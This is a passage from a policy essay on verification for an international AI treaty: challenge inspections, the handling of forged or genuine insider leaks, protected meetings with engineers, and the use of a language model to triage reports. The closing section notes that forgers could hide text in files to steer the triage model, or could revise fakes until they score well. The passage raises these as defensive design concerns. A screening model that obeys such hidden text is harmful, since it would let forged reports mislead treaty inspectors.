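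Partial penalties are the hardest to reconcile with the rule. Baker and colleagues intend them to deter a party from splitting one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones, which is a real danger. But a forger could exploit the penalty by sending five leaks to create five ambiguities. If the body treated the leaks as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, they would raise a 5% probability to 63%, although one person might have written them all. Leaks should therefore not count towards a partial penalty unless outside evidence supports them.

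### Who can start an inspection

A challenge inspection is more forceful than a request for records, but it can settle an allegation much faster. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes one easy to start. Any member state can request an inspection of a site in another member's territory. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

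The two versions of the MIRI draft instead require approval before an inspection can start. On a council of the same size, the majority rule in *Article X* would require 21 votes in favor, while the consensus rule of Scher and colleagues would let a single objection prevent the inspection. The accused party's allies can therefore block an inspection much more easily under either version than under the chemical weapons treaty.

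No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states do not request these inspections when a great power backs the violator. They want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. Their proposed monitoring network would use electricity-grid data, chip exports and cloud-computing records. An automatic trigger would also be harder to set off with a forged memo, but it could miss a small data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

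The MIRI draft avoids the need for an accuser in another way. Its council can act on an analysis by the body's own information division, so an insider's report could lead to an inspection even if no state endorsed it. This helps insiders whose governments would rather stay quiet. It may also mean nobody's reputation is at stake if the report turns out to be forged.

A treaty could combine these approaches. The body's staff would check whether an outside record confirmed at least one important claim in the leak. If it did, the inspection would go ahead unless three quarters of the council voted to stop it. This would define the "credible information" that the draft requires, and would prevent an accused party with one powerful ally from blocking the inspection. If states did not trust the staff, an international judge could make the check instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*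 (2026) similarly argues that warrants would probably need to be international, to avoid lax self-policing and overreach by foreign authorities.

The test needs an exception for sites that nobody can check from outside, such as an underground hall with its own power supply. One way to decide is to compare the cost of a wasted visit with the benefit of finding a violation:

minimum probability = cost of a wasted visit / (cost of a wasted visit + benefit of finding a violation)

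If the benefit of finding a violation is ten times the loss from a wasted visit, a visit is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above 1/11, or about 9%. An unsupported memo that raised the probability to 10% would just justify a visit. But the draft limits inspections to 20 a year, which increases the loss from a wasted visit, so the body should visit such a site only when it has no stronger candidates.

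Both versions of the draft give the party 24 hours to grant access once the council calls an inspection. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard to remove 4,000 H100s, or about 500 servers at eight chips each. But the party could delete the training records in minutes, so inspectors might find the chips and still not learn what they had computed.

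### Pointing to a fact instead of proving a case

An insider can start this process without a document by telling the body where to look. In the example, the engineer could have left out the memo and just told the body when the chips were shut down. The meter reading would have been almost as informative, and she would have had no file to copy or hide.

A useful fact for checking a leak is one that somebody else has recorded and that would be unlikely if the allegation were false. To protect the leaker, it should also be something many colleagues know. For example, a shutdown that 300 people noticed is a better choice than a remark made in a meeting of six.

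The protected meetings that Baker and colleagues propose would help insiders find such facts. Under the simplest arrangement, the developer loads its declarations, such as the training code and how it divided its chips among projects, onto a personal computer. An engineer reads the parts about her own work while a representative of each side supervises from where neither can see the screen or keyboard. If the declaration says her project ended in April but her team was still using the chips in June, she can report the discrepancy. The body can then examine the power records for several months, including June.

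The developer could send impostors or leave out people who know too much. Baker and colleagues suggest checking visitors against publications and social media, testing whether they know what someone in their job should, and comparing the number of staff sent with the number normal for such work. Anyone sent to deceive the body could also use the visit to reveal the deception. For suppliers with around 100,000 employees, such as the chipmaker TSMC, the body would see only the most relevant staff. Others could use anonymous internet channels if nobody was watching them closely.

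Meetings still depend on someone being willing to talk. Suppose 12 people know about a violation and each has a 10% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. If the party chose only loyal staff, each with a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would fall to 22%. Visits from people outside that group therefore matter, because they may notice missing chips or odd power bills without knowing the secret.

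### Silenced insiders and harassed parties

The rule makes the body, rather than the insider, responsible for finding proof. Some insiders may still decide that reporting is pointless, since an engineer could risk prison to send a genuine memo and then learn that it cannot prove anything by itself. The body could respond by publishing examples of facts that have helped it, without details that identify a case. Demanding strict proof before opening an inquiry would discourage insiders far more.

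The objection is stronger for violations that leave no outside record. If a developer falsifies a safety test, a truthful researcher may be able to point only to the developer's own files. The body could ask to repeat the test under its own supervision, but a refusal would leave the allegation unproven. The body should keep such reports on file, since a second insider might later describe the same test without having seen the first report.

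A party might make the opposite complaint, that rivals can harass it if inquiries are too easy to start. The first checks need not burden the party, because the body can compare a leak with records it already holds. If each comparison takes one person a day, the 205 reports in the earlier example would keep one employee busy for about a year. Questions burden the party more, so the body could send them in monthly batches and keep them confidential.

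Experience with the chemical weapons treaty suggests that states use inspections too little, even when the rules make them easy to start. This is limited reassurance about fabricated leaks, because only a state can request an inspection under that treaty, and it must do so openly, whereas anonymous reports take almost no effort to send.

Penalties could deter some bad-faith reports. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the council must consider whether a state that abuses the procedure should pay some of the inspection's cost. An AI treaty could also temporarily suspend that state's right to request inspections. These penalties should apply only when the body has shown that a party knowingly planted a report, because states penalized for every mistaken suspicion would stop raising honest ones. Penalties would rarely reach a party that uses an anonymous account, so the body should rely more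 on making planted reports ineffective than on punishing the senders.

### AI-assisted triage

A language model could help staff with the first checks by translating reports, listing the claims that outside records might confirm, and comparing those claims with the party's declarations. It could also find reports that share unusual details and may therefore have a common source, so that staff do not mistake one forger's reports for independent accounts.

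Like the watermark detectors, the model should run on the body's own computers. It should not be able to reject a report, because a forger with access to a similar model could revise a fake until it scored well, while an honest insider would send a clumsy first draft. A forger might also hide text in a file to influence the model.

Even if staff use the model only to rank reports, they may never reach those at the bottom. They should read a large random sample of these low-ranked reports. Suppose the model puts 900 of 1,000 reports at the bottom, and 9 of those 900 are genuine. Staff who read 50 of the 900 at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one genuine report. If they read 300, the chance would be about 97%.
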